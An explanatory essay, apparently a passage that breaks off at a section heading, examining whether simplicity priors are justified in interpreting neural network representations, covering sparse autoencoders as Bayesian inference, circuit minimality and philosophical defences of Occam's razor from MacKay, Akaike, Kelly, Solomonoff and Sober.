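# Whether simplicity priors are justified when interpreting neural network representations

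## What is a simplicity prior, and where does interpretability use one?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network. Researchers can read every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and every intermediate result, but it is harder to settle what those numbers mean. Two interpretations often fit them about equally well, and researchers then usually keep the simpler one. A simplicity prior formalizes this habit by assigning simpler hypotheses a higher probability than complicated ones before anyone weighs the evidence.

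The choice between competing explanations comes up in practice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, which applies the philosophy of science to interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case where two teams analysed the same algorithmic task in the same model and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although each account looked valid on its own. Without some rule for choosing between such accounts, a reader can only suspend judgement or go by taste.

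### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, analyzes a small language model whose main layer has 512 neurons, so that layer produces an activation of 512 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

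The obvious way to read such a vector is neuron by neuron, and it mostly fails. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, and researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space, that is, a fixed pattern across all the neurons at once. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly so. The crowding does little harm as long as few features are active together, because then the overlaps seldom interfere. On this picture an activation x is approximately a weighted sum,

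x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. Most of the f's are zero.

An interpretation is a hypothesis about what an internal representation encodes or does. Bricken and colleagues interpret one direction, or feature, as representing Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. But in sampled texts the feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", and when the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, the feature is typically active only on the second. A longer interpretation could list these exceptions and fit better. A simplicity prior bears on whether the exceptions are part of what the feature encodes or accidents of the method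 that found it.

### The prior in bits

Let L(H) be the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H in some fixed code. The simplicity prior is then

P(H) ∝ 2^(−L(H)),

so every additional bit halves the credence. The formula makes sense as a probability because, in any code where no complete message is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. The lengths depend on the code, and a change of language can change which of two hypotheses is simpler.

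Suppose the short interpretation of some direction takes 12 bits and the longer one, with its exceptions, takes 20. The prior odds are 2^(−12) to 2^(−20), or 256 to 1 in favour of the short one. Now suppose experiments give results that are 1,024 times as probable under the longer interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are 1,024/256, or 4 to 1 in favour of the longer one. If these are the only two candidates, the longer interpretation has a posterior probability of 80%.

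A prior of this kind therefore penalizes complexity without forbidding it. If one interpretation is eight bits longer than another, the evidence must favor it by more than 256 to 1 to make it the more probable of the two. More data can usually provide that evidence. But if the two interpretations predict every possible observation equally well, no amount of data can change the original odds, and all the confidence in the shorter interpretation comes from the prior.

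Taking logarithms turns the same rule into a score, log₂ P(data | H) − L(H), which rises as H fits the data better and falls as H gets longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a difference of this form, log accuracy minus a measure of complexity, to define a "hard-to-vary" explanation as one that no small edit improves.

### The prior inside a sparse autoencoder

Nobody has to write down P(H) to use one. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool with which Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic direction, contains a prior that its formula never mentions. An SAE is a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder computes the strengths f from the activation x, setting any negative value to zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction x̂. In the study of the 512-neuron layer, the dictionaries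 ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error.

The formula looks like plain engineering. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show how to read it as Bayesian inference. With the dictionary held fixed, the derivation takes three steps:

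1. Assume that an activation equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of x given the strengths f is then proportional to exp(−‖x − x̂‖²/2σ²).
2. Assume that each strength independently follows a Laplace distribution, with probability density proportional to exp(−ν|f|). This has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides.
3. Multiply the two, as Bayes' rule requires, and take the negative logarithm. The result is ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² + ν(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), plus a constant.

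Multiplying through by 2σ² gives back the SAE objective, with λ = 2σ²ν. The strengths that minimise the objective are thus the most probable ones for someone who starts from the Laplace prior. The encoder never outputs a negative strength, so only the positive half of the Laplace distribution applies. The encoder also computes the strengths in a single pass and may miss the true minimum, so an SAE only approximates this inference.

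The penalty produces exact zeros because its slope does not shrink near zero. Suppose a single feature f is fitted to a single number x by minimising (x − f)² + λ|f|. At f = 0, a small increase in f changes the objective at the rate λ − 2x. If x is below λ/2, that rate is positive, so f stays at zero. A squared penalty has no such threshold. Still, the Laplace prior is a rough way to express the belief that few features are active, because the best fits under an L1 prior can be sparse while random draws from it are not, as Mencattini and colleagues point out.

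Other SAE designs come closer to that belief. Some penalise the number n of active features directly, a penalty that Lubana and colleagues translate into a prior proportional to exp(−ηn). This is the simplicity prior of the previous section, with each active feature counted as η/ln 2 bits. TopK autoencoders keep exactly K features per activation, so the matching prior assigns zero probability to any other number.

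The penalty also brings in assumptions about time or space, which a researcher who chose it for sparsity may not notice. Training adds up one penalty per token, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the prior treats the features active on one token as independent of those active on the token before. It also implies that the average number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end. But when Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two language models, the activations took up more dimensions as a text went on, and up to 80% of their variance was predictable from the preceding 500 tokens. Mencattini and colleagues make a similar point about images, where shuffling the patches of a picture leaves the objective unchanged.

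Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, warns that treating the L1 penalty as a Laplace prior is only one of several equally acceptable Bayesian interpretations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the same L1 objective from a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. This model places an exponential prior on the overall strength and a uniform prior on the proportions. So although the Gaussian and Laplace assumptions justify minimising this objective, someone who minimises it may hold other assumptions, or none.

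### Circuit minimality

A circuit is a set of components and connections inside a network that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind some behaviour. A well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks out the indirect object of a sentence, so that the model continues "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three criteria for circuits, which they take from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of that example. The circuit must reproduce the behaviour on its own. It must be complete, so that knocking out the same components in the circuit and in the full model leaves the two performing alike. It must also be minimal, with no components that its function does not need.

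To test minimality, a researcher looks for a setting, possibly with other components already removed, in which removing the component in question changes performance substantially. If the researcher finds no such setting, the component does not belong in the circuit. The researcher must choose how large the change has to be, and that threshold acts as a penalty per component, much as λ does in an SAE. It can also exclude real parts of the network whose contributions are small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the three criteria are in tension and that there may be no circuit that satisfies them all.

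### Three measures of simplicity

The circuit criterion counts components, while the prior above counts bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate three measures:

- The number of entities that an interpretation posits. Circuit minimality uses this measure, and so does SAE sparsity, which counts active features.
- Description length, the number of bits needed to state the interpretation in a given code.
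- Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs the interpretation. No general procedure can compute it, so in practice it serves as an ideal.

The first two can disagree badly. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a code for sending activations and count the bits it uses. Their example is an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 dictionary entries, of which 65 are active on a token. Naming one active entry takes log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so a token takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

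An absurd dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. It would need only one active entry for any text, making it as simple as possible by a count of active features. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so specifying that entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,000 bits. By description length, the ordinary SAE is simpler. This comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing. It also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Those bits add little for 25,000 entries spread over a large dataset, but they make up nearly all of the absurd dictionary's description length.

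### Five uses of simplicity

Researchers who "prefer the simpler interpretation" may be doing any of five things. The example of the 12-bit and 20-bit interpretations, where the evidence favors the 20-bit one by 1,024 to 1, shows how much the results can differ.

Simplicity may inform credence, meaning how strongly we believe an interpretation is true. The calculated odds then favor the longer interpretation by 4 to 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use simplicity this way when they count it among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

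When simplicity is used as a penalty in fitting, its weight in the score is adjustable. The longer interpretation gains 10 bits of fit (log₂ 1,024) and loses 8 bits times the weight, so it scores higher whenever the weight is below 1.25. At a weight of 1, the score agrees with the credence. Practitioners, however, set such weights by what works. Bricken and colleagues guided their choices by whether features looked interpretable on inspection, how often they fired, how good the reconstruction was, and how well the method did on toy models with a known answer.

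A tie-breaker has no effect in this example because there is no tie, so the longer interpretation keeps its lead of 1,024 to 1. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey state Occam's razor as a tie-breaker, to be applied "all else equal", but their working definition is stronger. It picks the shortest description among all SAEs whose error is below a set tolerance, so those SAEs count as equal even if some fit somewhat worse than others.

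Simplicity can also limit which interpretations are allowed. A cap of 16 bits would exclude the longer interpretation whatever the evidence. TopK autoencoders cap the number of active features, which can make it possible to identify a single dictionary when many would otherwise fit equally well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its entries. The conditions are that every activation uses at most k entries, the reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and the dictionary never maps two different k-entry combinations to the same activation. The theorem does not show whether a real network meets these conditions.

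Finally, simplicity may be the goal. A researcher can believe the 20-bit interpretation and still work with the 12-bit one because it is easier to hold in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the extreme case of a complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input. The record is accurate, causal and testable, but they do not count it as a good explanation, because it compresses nothing. Without compression, it is not useful to a human reader.

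### Four things that may be simple

Only the first of these uses claims that simpler interpretations are more often true, and that claim needs a reason. The usual reason starts a long way from the interpretation. Four things may be simple or complex:

- the world, meaning whatever process produced the training data;
- the learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs, however the network computes it;
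- the internal representation, meaning the activations and the features in them;
- the interpretation, which is what the researcher writes down.

A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. For example, it could add two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up their sum in a memorised table of 10,000 entries. The interpretation "it adds the two numbers" is short and describes the function correctly, but it is wrong about how the network computes it. The interpretation therefore lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an interpretation matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

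The argument for a simplicity prior is that the world is simple, so a network trained on data from it learns a simple function and computes that function with a simple internal representation. If so, among interpretations that fit equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be faithful.

Bricken and colleagues make most of this argument in one paragraph. They cite a long-standing hypothesis that many natural latent variables in the world (the hidden causes of what we observe) are sparse. They add that the few features already known in language models look very sparse, and that toy models can store many sparse features in few dimensions. For these reasons, they look for a sparse decomposition. As a separate check, they use the features' effects on the model's output, which are not available to the autoencoder. They stay agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether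 features are a convenient description. If a step in the argument fails, the simplicity of the world is no longer a reason to believe simple interpretations, though these may still be true, and the other four uses of simplicity may have their own justifications.

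## Why expect the simpler explanation of nature to be true?

Isaac Newton opened the third book of his *Principia* with rules of reasoning. In the first, he told natural philosophers to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what they observe, because nature "is pleased with simplicity". Scientists now usually call this preference for simple explanations Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, notes that people often defend it by appealing to beauty or to its past success.

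The past success of simple explanations is less impressive than it sounds. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that alchemists posited only three or four elements, whereas chemistry needs more than ninety. A single kind of carbon atom would be enough to explain carbon's chemical behaviour, but carbon has several chemically identical isotopes. Physicists also long assumed that the laws of particle physics do not distinguish between left and right. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, note that this simple principle turned out to be false, and that Lee and Yang won a Nobel Prize for helping to overturn it.

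People may also count the successes of simple theories unfairly. The philosopher W. V. Quine suspected that we tend to see the simple and miss the complex. His example was the white streaks that run down a printed page where the spaces between words line up. They always look straight or gently curved because we don't notice the crooked ones. *Simplicity is not truth-indicative* adds that people tend to elaborate a failing theory instead of starting again. If so, many complicated theories on record became complicated because they were already failing.

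### Uniformity of nature

Even a perfect record would help only if the future resembles the past. In what is now called the problem of induction, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption. Logic can't rule out that bread will stop being nourishing tomorrow, since we can imagine this without contradiction. An argument from experience ("it has always worked so far") already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

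Hume argued that we can't justify the uniformity of nature, the assumption that unobserved cases follow the same regularities as observed ones. A defender of simplicity can assume it anyway, on the grounds that science can't do without it, and argue that preferring the simple hypothesis just means expecting the observed pattern to continue.

But which pattern is that? Harman (1988) imagines someone who has to work out a function F from a few of its values, such as F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18. The obvious hypothesis is

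F(X) = 2X.

But infinitely many others fit too, among them

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9).

The added product is zero at X = 1, 3, 4 and 9, so data from those four points cannot separate the two. At X = 5 the first formula gives 10 and the second gives −22. Both are regularities, and each holds for every X without exception. Someone who believes that nature is uniform therefore still has no reason to expect 10. (Nelson Goodman's riddle about the colour of emeralds makes the same point with invented predicates in place of formulas.)

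The natural reply is that the simplest of the regularities that fit is the one that continues. This may well be right, but it reverses the argument. Uniformity was supposed to support simplicity, but now we have to judge what is simple before we can say what uniformity predicts. Quine also puts simplicity first when he writes of belief in the simplicity of nature, "and hence in the uniformity of nature". Another reply, which some philosophers have made about induction generally, is that preferring simple hypotheses is part of what we mean by being scientific. That may be what the word means, but it leaves open whether being scientific in this sense leads to the truth.

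### Simplicity as a basic sign of truth

If the preference for simplicity cannot be derived from anything more basic, it may itself be a basic principle. Swinburne (1997), in *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth*, holds that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other available one, and that this is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle", meaning one we know without relying on observation. Grünbaum (2007), in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?*, lists the conditions on this thesis, which are that the theories have equal scope, make the data equally probable, and fit equally well with background knowledge. The condition on scope matters because we can always make a theory more likely to be true by having it claim less.

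Since the theories make the data equally probable, Swinburne's principle can only be a claim about their priors.

Sober (1990), in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, doubts that anyone can set such priors by reason alone. In his example, a doctor treating a patient with a red rash can find the prior probability of measles by looking up how common it is in the patient's population. Newton's theory of gravity was not drawn from a population of theories, so it has no such frequency. If two scientists start with different priors for it, they need something beyond their own opinions to settle who is right, and Sober thinks no a priori principle has supplied it. He finds earlier attempts to derive the probabilities from the structure of a scientist's language unpromising, since scientists can extend or shrink their language at will.

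Swinburne's side can answer that a person with no preference among the infinitely many formulas that fit Harman's numbers could not predict the next number. This shows that we need some prior, but not that it must favour simplicity.

Another answer relies on a weaker assumption. White (2005), in *Why favour simplicity?*, grants that it looks extravagant to assume in advance that the world is more likely to be simple than complex, but argues that a far more modest assumption is enough. A numerical example shows how this could be so. Suppose one simple hypothesis and 900 complex ones fit the data, and someone is 90% sure that the truth is complex. If she spreads that 90% evenly, each complex hypothesis gets 0.1% and the simple one gets 10%. She then thinks the simple hypothesis is probably false, but a hundred times as probable as any single rival.

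The even spread is also an assumption. If she had put half of her credence on one particular complex hypothesis, that hypothesis would have come out more probable than the simple one. Smith (2008), in *Oversimplification*, makes a similar complaint about White's own case, which concerns a "black box" machine with a dial and a pointer. He argues that White needs assumptions at least as controversial as the principle he wants to support.

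### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

MacKay tries to get the preference for simplicity out of the data. Suppose that one hypothesis allows 10 outcomes and makes them equally probable, while another does the same for 1,000 outcomes, including those 10. The first gives each of its outcomes a probability of 1/10 and the second gives each of its outcomes 1/1,000. If we then observe an outcome that both allow, the odds shift by

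(1/10) / (1/1,000) = 100

in favour of the first. Someone who began with even odds now gives it a probability of 99%. The first hypothesis took a risk to earn this, since any of the other 990 outcomes would have refuted it. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows more of them has less to give to each.

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number is the previous one plus some whole number n. Another is that each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and c, d and e are fractions. Both fit the sequence, the second with c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, but the first predicts that the next number is 15 and the second predicts −19.9.

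To compare the two hypotheses, MacKay must assign prior probabilities to their parameters. For the first hypothesis, he lets the first number and n each take any of the 101 whole numbers from −50 to 50. Only one pair produces the data, so the probability of the data under this hypothesis is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. For the second, he gives each fraction a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. After allowing for equal fractions such as 1/11 and 2/22, he finds that the data have a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Although he gave the two hypotheses equal priors, "add n" is about forty million times more probable given the data.

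With a continuous parameter the penalty takes the form of what MacKay calls an Occam factor. Roughly,

P(data | H) ≈ (best fit that H can achieve) × (width after the data / width before the data),

where the widths are the ranges of parameter values that were plausible at each stage. A parameter that could have been anywhere in a range of 100 units, and that the data pin down to within 1 unit, costs the hypothesis a factor of 100. The same calculation explains why coincidences look suspicious. In a picture of a tree with a box sticking out on either side of the trunk, there might be one box behind the tree or two. Two boxes would have to match in height and colour by chance, and each would need an edge hidden from view. With 20 possible heights and 16 colours, MacKay puts the odds at roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of a single box.

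All of these calculations penalise hypotheses for what they leave free to vary, which isn't quite the same as penalising complexity. If the three fractions in the cubic formula are fixed in advance, so that only the first number is free, the formula gives the data a probability of 1/101. The fixed rule "add 4" gives them the same probability, so the data don't favour either rule. They even favour the fixed cubic over the family "add n" by 101 to 1.

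On MacKay's assumptions, "add 4" still seems much better because of how he divided up the prior probability. He gave each family half and then shared each half among the family's members. "Add 4" starts with 1/101 of its half, and the cubic rule starts with about one part in four billion of its half. The ratio of these two shares is the same forty million. So for individual rules the preference was there before the data, and it came from giving the two families equal weight. That step is open to Sober's warning that giving alternatives equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any leads to contradictions, because we can divide up the same possibilities in different ways.

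MacKay accepts that his number rests on subjective assumptions and says that no one can make inferences without some. He adds that their details matter less as the data grow, and that the qualitative effect remains, because a hypothesis with more free parameters can always predict a greater variety of data. The fixed cubic is also somewhat unfair, because nobody would have singled it out before seeing the sequence. A hypothesis that someone tailors to the data should be penalized for that choice, and I take it that most scientists would agree. But setting the penalty means counting the alternatives from which the hypothesis was chosen, which again requires a view about which alternatives belong together.

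Some statisticians would rather not choose between simpler and more complex models. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that a modeller should keep every coefficient and shrink some toward zero. The post allows that this may be equivalent, at some deep level, to choosing a simpler model, since a small coefficient takes fewer bits to write down. MacKay says that ideal Bayesian predictions average over all the models, weighted by their probabilities. This gives the simpler model more weight without discarding the others.

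### Noise and overfitting

Measurement error is a reason to prefer simple curves even if one expects the truth to be complicated. When a researcher fits a set of points with a straight line, then a quadratic, then a cubic, each family of curves contains the one before it, so the best fit never gets worse. But the points combine the true curve with random error, and a very flexible curve will overfit, meaning it will bend to follow the error. In Norton's example, an eighth-degree polynomial passes closer to the data than a straight line does, and strays from the true line as a result.

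In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew their colleagues' attention to a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which says how large the correction should be. As *Simplicity in Model Selection* recalls, this came as a revelation to philosophers of science, who had thought of simplicity as something that takes insight to judge, and now saw statisticians building it into rules. Akaike's criterion scores a family of curves by

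log L − k,

where log L is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. On average, each parameter raises the fit to the old data by half a unit merely by following the errors, and lowers the fit to new data by another half. Subtracting k corrects for both.

Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20, and an eighth-degree polynomial with nine parameters has one of −15. Subtracting the number of parameters from each gives scores of −22 and −24, so we should expect the line to predict better. If the polynomial's log-likelihood were −12, its score would be −21, and we should expect it to predict better than the line.

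The result holds on average and for large samples. It assumes that new data come from the same process as the old, so it does not solve Hume's problem. It also concerns prediction rather than truth. If the true curve bends slightly and the data are few and noisy, a straight line may well predict better than a fitted curve of the right shape, even when we know the line is false. If the measurements contain no error, there is no noise to overfit, and the result does not help us choose between two curves that pass exactly through every point, which is Harman's problem.

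Norton adds that the method works only when it suits the subject. The analyst has to know how errors arise, choose variables that suit the process, and order the families of curves so that the most likely or strongest influences come first. Defenders of the criterion can accept all of this and still value it for its predictions. Their argument assumes noisy data and a stable process, which is a much weaker assumption than that the world is simple.

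### The fewest changes of mind

Kevin Kelly argues that preferring the simplest theory is the most efficient way to reach the truth. He doesn't claim that the simplest theory is probably true, or even that it predicts well. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) measures efficiency by how often a scientist picks a false answer, how often she reverses her opinion, and how late the reversals come. He proves that she minimises all three in the worst case if and only if she chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it for as long as it remains the simplest.

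Suppose a box will emit some finite number of particles, with no limit on the wait between them, and two scientists want to know the total. Anna always answers with the number she has seen so far, which is the simplest answer that fits. Ben answers "one" before any particle has appeared. If none comes, he must eventually switch to "zero", or he would never reach the truth about a box that emits nothing. If a particle appears after he switches, he goes back to "one", his second reversal, while Anna has reversed only once. Anyone who guesses more particles than have appeared can be forced into an extra reversal in the same way.

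Nothing in the argument makes Anna's first answer, "zero", likely to be true. Fitzpatrick (2013) presses this objection in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, arguing that Kelly's result gives no reason for confidence in a simple theory's claims about the world, and so no reason to rely on the theory for practical predictions, although people rely on well-tested theories all the time. Norton classes the result as advice about searching. It is quicker to test a linear law before a tenth-degree polynomial, even in a world where neither is more common.

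A commenter in the forum discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* objects to the emphasis on worst cases, saying that the rules of the game amount to assuming a maximally hostile nature and tell us little about more typical settings. Another replies that Kelly at least avoids assuming a prior that favours simplicity. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, similarly argue that the rival defences cannot explain how simplicity helps anyone find true theories "unless one already assumes that the truth is simple".

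### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was supposed to work for any subject whatever. Imagine a general-purpose computer that reads a program made of random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance that it reads a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a sequence of data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

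M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where each p stops at the point where the output first contains x. Data that a short program can produce thus receive a high probability. To predict the next item, one compares M for the different continuations of x.

The case for Solomonoff's prior rests on a limit to how much a Bayesian can lose by not knowing the truth at the start. Suppose she gives the true hypothesis a prior weight w. Her probability for any sequence of data is then at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Her total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence becomes. If w = 2^(−20), the limit is 20 bits, which is very little over a million observations. Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, so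 a limit of this kind holds whichever of them is true.

Sterkenburg, in *Occam's data-compressor*, lays out the argument that people have drawn from this: predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so Occam's razor is justified. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, translates the argument into Bayesian terms and concludes that it has "no such justificatory force". He argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is better seen as a specific assumption he calls effectiveness, which is roughly that a computer could capture the process behind the data.

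The proof of the guarantee above uses only the fact that w is greater than zero, so it would also work for a prior that gave some long programs more weight than some short ones. The argument assumes that the process is computable and concludes that a predictor designed for computable processes will do well, which is close to circular and does not depend on simplicity.

A supporter may answer that computability is a very weak assumption. Perhaps it is, but the supporter is then defending a different assumption. The method also can't be carried out in full. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses a generalised version of an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet the two requirements of computability that motivate it. Putnam's basic idea is that, for any computable method of prediction, one can write a program that runs the method and always outputs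 whatever the method assigns a lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, and the method predicts it wrongly at every step. Solomonoff's prior, like any prior counted in bits, also depends on the choice of language.

### Local facts in place of a general rule

Sober suspects that it is a mistake to look for a general defence of simplicity. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's simplicity can make it more plausible only by raising its prior probability or the probability it gives to the data. Sober argues that whether simplicity affects either one depends on facts about the subject being studied, and he gives an example of each from evolutionary biology.

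When wolves attack, musk oxen form a circle with the adult males on the outside. One explanation is group selection: herds that did this survived better. The biologist George Williams preferred an explanation he considered simpler, in which each animal does what is best for itself. Against a predator the size of a wolf, a large male does best to stand and fight, while females and young do best to run to the middle. Both explanations predict the circle, so a preference for one over the other must come from the priors.

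In Sober's reconstruction, animals that take risks for others leave fewer offspring than the rest of their herd, so the trait tends to die out. Group selection can save it only if herds differ enough from one another, and if they start new herds and go extinct quickly enough. Williams thought these conditions were rare. If he was right, this fact about animal populations justifies giving group selection a low prior. That reason no longer applies once a biologist finds a species that meets the conditions, however complicated the explanation may look.

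The second example concerns family trees. Pigeons and sparrows have wings, iguanas do not, and we assume that the common ancestor of all three had none. If pigeons and sparrows are the closer relatives, wings need to have evolved only once, but if sparrows are closer to iguanas, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists who follow the principle of parsimony choose the tree that requires fewer changes.

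Sober shows that the choice depends on how likely change is along each branch. If every branch has a 10% chance of ending in a different state from the one it started in, the observed pattern has a probability of 0.081 on the first tree and 0.009 on the second, so the data favour the simpler tree by 9 to 1. If the chance is 50% on every branch, the two probabilities are equal and the wings don't favour either tree. If change is much more likely on some branches than on others, the data can favour the tree with more changes.

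Norton argues, in his material theory of induction, that facts about each subject license the inferences people draw about it, and that an appeal to simplicity is shorthand for those facts. Someone who finds a line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach will conclude that one bird made them, rather than two one-legged birds hopping in step. One bird is the simpler hypothesis. If the sand is covered with tracks running in all directions, one bird is still simpler than many, but hardly anyone would believe that one bird made them all. What people know about birds explains both judgements, while a rule favouring fewer causes would give the wrong answer in the second case.

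Newton illustrated his rules of reasoning by assigning the same cause to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. He was wrong, because the sun shines by nuclear fusion. Norton attributes the mistake to a background belief that only burning was likely to produce such intense light.

Two examples from biology cannot prove a claim about all of science, and Sober describes his case as prima facie. The local view doesn't solve Hume's problem either, because we had to generalise from earlier observations to learn about birds and herds. Its advantage is that its assumptions are specific enough to check. A biologist can measure how often a trait changes, but it is hard to say what observation would count against the claim that nature is simple. According to a discussion of his later book *Ockham's Razors* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sober holds that arguments from parsimony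 always rely on assumptions of this kind and need not assume a simple world.

The table sets out what each defence assumes and what it would establish.

| Defence | What it assumes | What follows if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of nature | Observed regularities continue, and the simplest one that fits is the one that does | The simplest regularity holds for new cases |
| A basic sign of truth (Swinburne) | We can know without observation that simpler theories have higher priors | The simplest of several equally good theories is the most probable |
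| Penalty on flexibility (MacKay) | Families of hypotheses start with similar priors, and each spreads its probability over what it allows | The less flexible family is more probable when both fit |
| Overfitting (Akaike; Forster and Sober) | The data contain noise, and new data come from the same process | Curves with fewer parameters often predict better, even if they are false |
| Fewest changes of mind (Kelly) | The aim is to reach the truth eventually, and worst cases are what count | Preferring the simplest theory keeps reversals to a minimum |
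| Universal prior (Solomonoff) | A computable process produces the data | Total prediction loss stays within a fixed limit |
| Local facts (Sober, Norton) | Particular facts about the subject make the simpler hypothesis more plausible | Simplicity is a guide in that subject, for as long as those facts hold |

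## Do those reasons carry over from nature to a trained network?

Most of these defences concern theories about nature. A neural network is a mathematical object that people made, so a reason to expect simple laws in physics does not apply to it directly. Someone who wants to extend the reason needs the argument outlined earlier, which leads from a simple world to simple representations. This transfer argument rests on two premises:

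1. The world is simple, and so are the data it produces.
2. A network that predicts those data well does so by modelling the world behind them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend something close to both premises. They hold that a system has structure when the process behind the observations takes fewer bits to describe than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. In their view, natural laws give the world this kind of structure, training data inherit it, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns that structure.

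### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems describe learning without any assumption like the first premise. Suppose a learner has to answer ten yes-or-no questions and has seen the answers to nine, all "yes". If all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of answers were equally likely at the start, the two that fit what the learner has seen are still equally likely, so guessing "yes" for the tenth is no better than guessing "no". In general, if we average over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on the cases it has not seen. A preference for simple answers can therefore help only if some problems are more common than others.

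Nearly all long sequences are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the sequence can output it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of 980 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average that weights all problems equally, as in the no free lunch theorem, is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) say that such data are extremely uncommon in practice, and that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, which suits the way neural networks generalise.

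This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make learning hopeless, but it doesn't support the transfer argument enough, because data can be far from random and still be very complex. If a text collection of 10 trillion bits compresses to a tenth of its size, a trillion bits remain. The reply is also about the data people usually train on, so it may not hold for a particular network.

### A network that memorised birthdays

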